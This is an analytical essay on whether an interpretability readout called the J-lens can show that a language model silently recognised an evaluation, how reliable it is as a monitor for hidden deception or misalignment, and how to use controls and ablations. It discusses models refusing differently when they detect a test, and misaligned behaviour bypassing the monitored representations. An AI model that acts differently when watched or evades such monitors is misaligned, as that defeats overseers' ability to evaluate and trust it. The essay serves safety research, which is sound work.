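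In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. The prompt injection case impressed Nanda because the lens suggested an explanation that was not obvious from the transcript. An investigator can test such an explanation by other means, and a false lead wastes only some time. Nanda recommends running the lens early in an investigation and treating an interesting reading as some, but not conclusive, evidence. If the lens showed test recognition during an evaluation, Nanda's probability that the model had silently recognised the test would rise "by a moderate amount".

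Gurnee and colleagues go further, suggesting that the lens could screen models for misalignment acquired in training and flag transcripts for review at scale. They also argue that if a model's strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, inspecting the right positions will reveal it. But they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, because a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it.

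The two positions differ mainly on how often the lens is wrong in ordinary use. Nanda expects many false positives when people use the lens to monitor for hidden deception, and none of the case studies measures the false positive rate. A high rate is acceptable for screening if reviewers have time to check the alarms, but it makes a conclusion about a single transcript unreliable. On the evidence so far, Nanda's position is safer for anyone writing a safety case.

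### Judging "the model knew it was a test"

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request during an evaluation. Its written reasoning never mentions a test, but the J-lens shows "test" and "fictional" just before the reply. A reviewer wants to know whether the model recognised the evaluation and refused because of it.

The reviewer should first ask what the words in the readout refer to. "Fictional" might describe a story in the prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it also appears when Claude plays another character. The reviewer can compare the readout with one from a real user's role-play request that has the same subject and style. If the words are just as prominent there, they are not evidence that the model recognised a test.

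If the words are more prominent in the evaluation, the reviewer should use the lens's detection and false alarm rates on comparable prompts to decide how much weight to give the reading. The reviewer should choose the words, layers and positions before looking at the transcript, because a search through thousands of readings will usually turn up something suspicious.

The evidence so far concerns only whether the concept of test recognition was present. To check whether it contributed to the refusal, the reviewer can remove it from the prompt's activations, then remove a matched concept as a control and compare the results. Suppose the model normally refuses in 90 percent of runs. If the rate falls to 86 percent when test recognition is removed and to 89 percent in the control, the model probably made some use of the concept, provided there were enough runs to rule out chance. The evaluation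 would still be a fairly good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. If removing test recognition instead lowers the rate to 40 percent, most of the refusals depended on recognising the test, and the original result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Judging "it did not know"

If the lens shows no sign of test recognition, that is evidence that the model did not recognise the test only when the lens would probably have shown recognition had it been there.

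*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) includes a check of this kind for a similar claim. The training made a model act as though a false statement in its prompt were true, and rewarded it for not citing the statement. The model might therefore still have disbelieved the statement without saying so. The J-lens showed no sign of words such as "false" in this model. It did show them when the original model read a false statement, and when a model trained to believe one false statement read a different one.

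These positive controls show that the lens can detect disbelief in related models, so the empty reading is much more informative. They don't rule out that the new training changed how the model represents disbelief. A stronger control would test the same trained model on a statement it is known to disbelieve.

Available detection rates are too low to support the claim that a model did not recognize a test. The J-lens's best median AUC in the work of Donnelly and colleagues was 0.717. If scores with and without recognition follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a detection rate of 66 percent with 34 percent false alarms. Finding no sign of recognition would then lower the probability that the model recognized the test from 50 to 34 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, a lens with 5 percent false alarms would have to detect 95 percent of real cases.

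Adding more readouts would help only if they missed different cases. On the Triggers dataset, the best J-lens score, the best probe and the activation oracle all had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53, so a developer would learn almost nothing from three negative results there.
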